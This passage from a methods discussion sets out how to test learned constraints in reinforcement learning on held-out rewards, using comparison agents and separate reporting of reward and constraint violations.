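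On Blocked Ant, Zhang and colleagues estimated the limit at −2.05 from a single trajectory, but the true limit is −3. A reward that peaks at x = −2.5 would expose this error, because an agent with the learned limit would stop almost half a unit short of the peak.

For each held-out reward, the designer trains a new policy under the learned constraint, with a new multiplier. *ILCL* does this for changed environments, training a separate policy in each new environment (10, 4 and 4 for its three tasks). If a method learns a correction, the designer should run it twice, once with the correction as a fixed penalty and once with it as a constraint, because the dispute over such methods depends on that choice.

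Each held-out reward needs the same two comparison agents as the original tasks, one that knows the true constraint and one that has none. If the agent with no constraint never breaks the true one, the task can't be used to detect a learned constraint that is too loose. Suppose the agent that knows the true constraint earns 100 points without violations. If an agent using the learned constraint earns 60 points without violations, the learned constraint is probably too strict. If it earns 120 points and breaks the true constraint in 30% of runs, the learned constraint is too loose, which explains the extra 20 points. Averaging these two results would hide both errors, so the designer should report reward and violations separately for each held-out task.

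As with recall on the original task, the designer should compute separate scores for regions where the demonstrations could show whether the constraint applies and regions where they couldn't. The designer can then add tasks while keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed, for instance by using 30 from one task, 10 from each of three, or 3 from each of ten. Any improvement in the held-out scores must come from the variety of tasks and not the amount of data.

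With six held-out rewards and ten seeds, testing each algorithm requires training 60 new policies. The two comparison agents need training only once per reward and seed, because the same agents can be reused for every algorithm in the suite.
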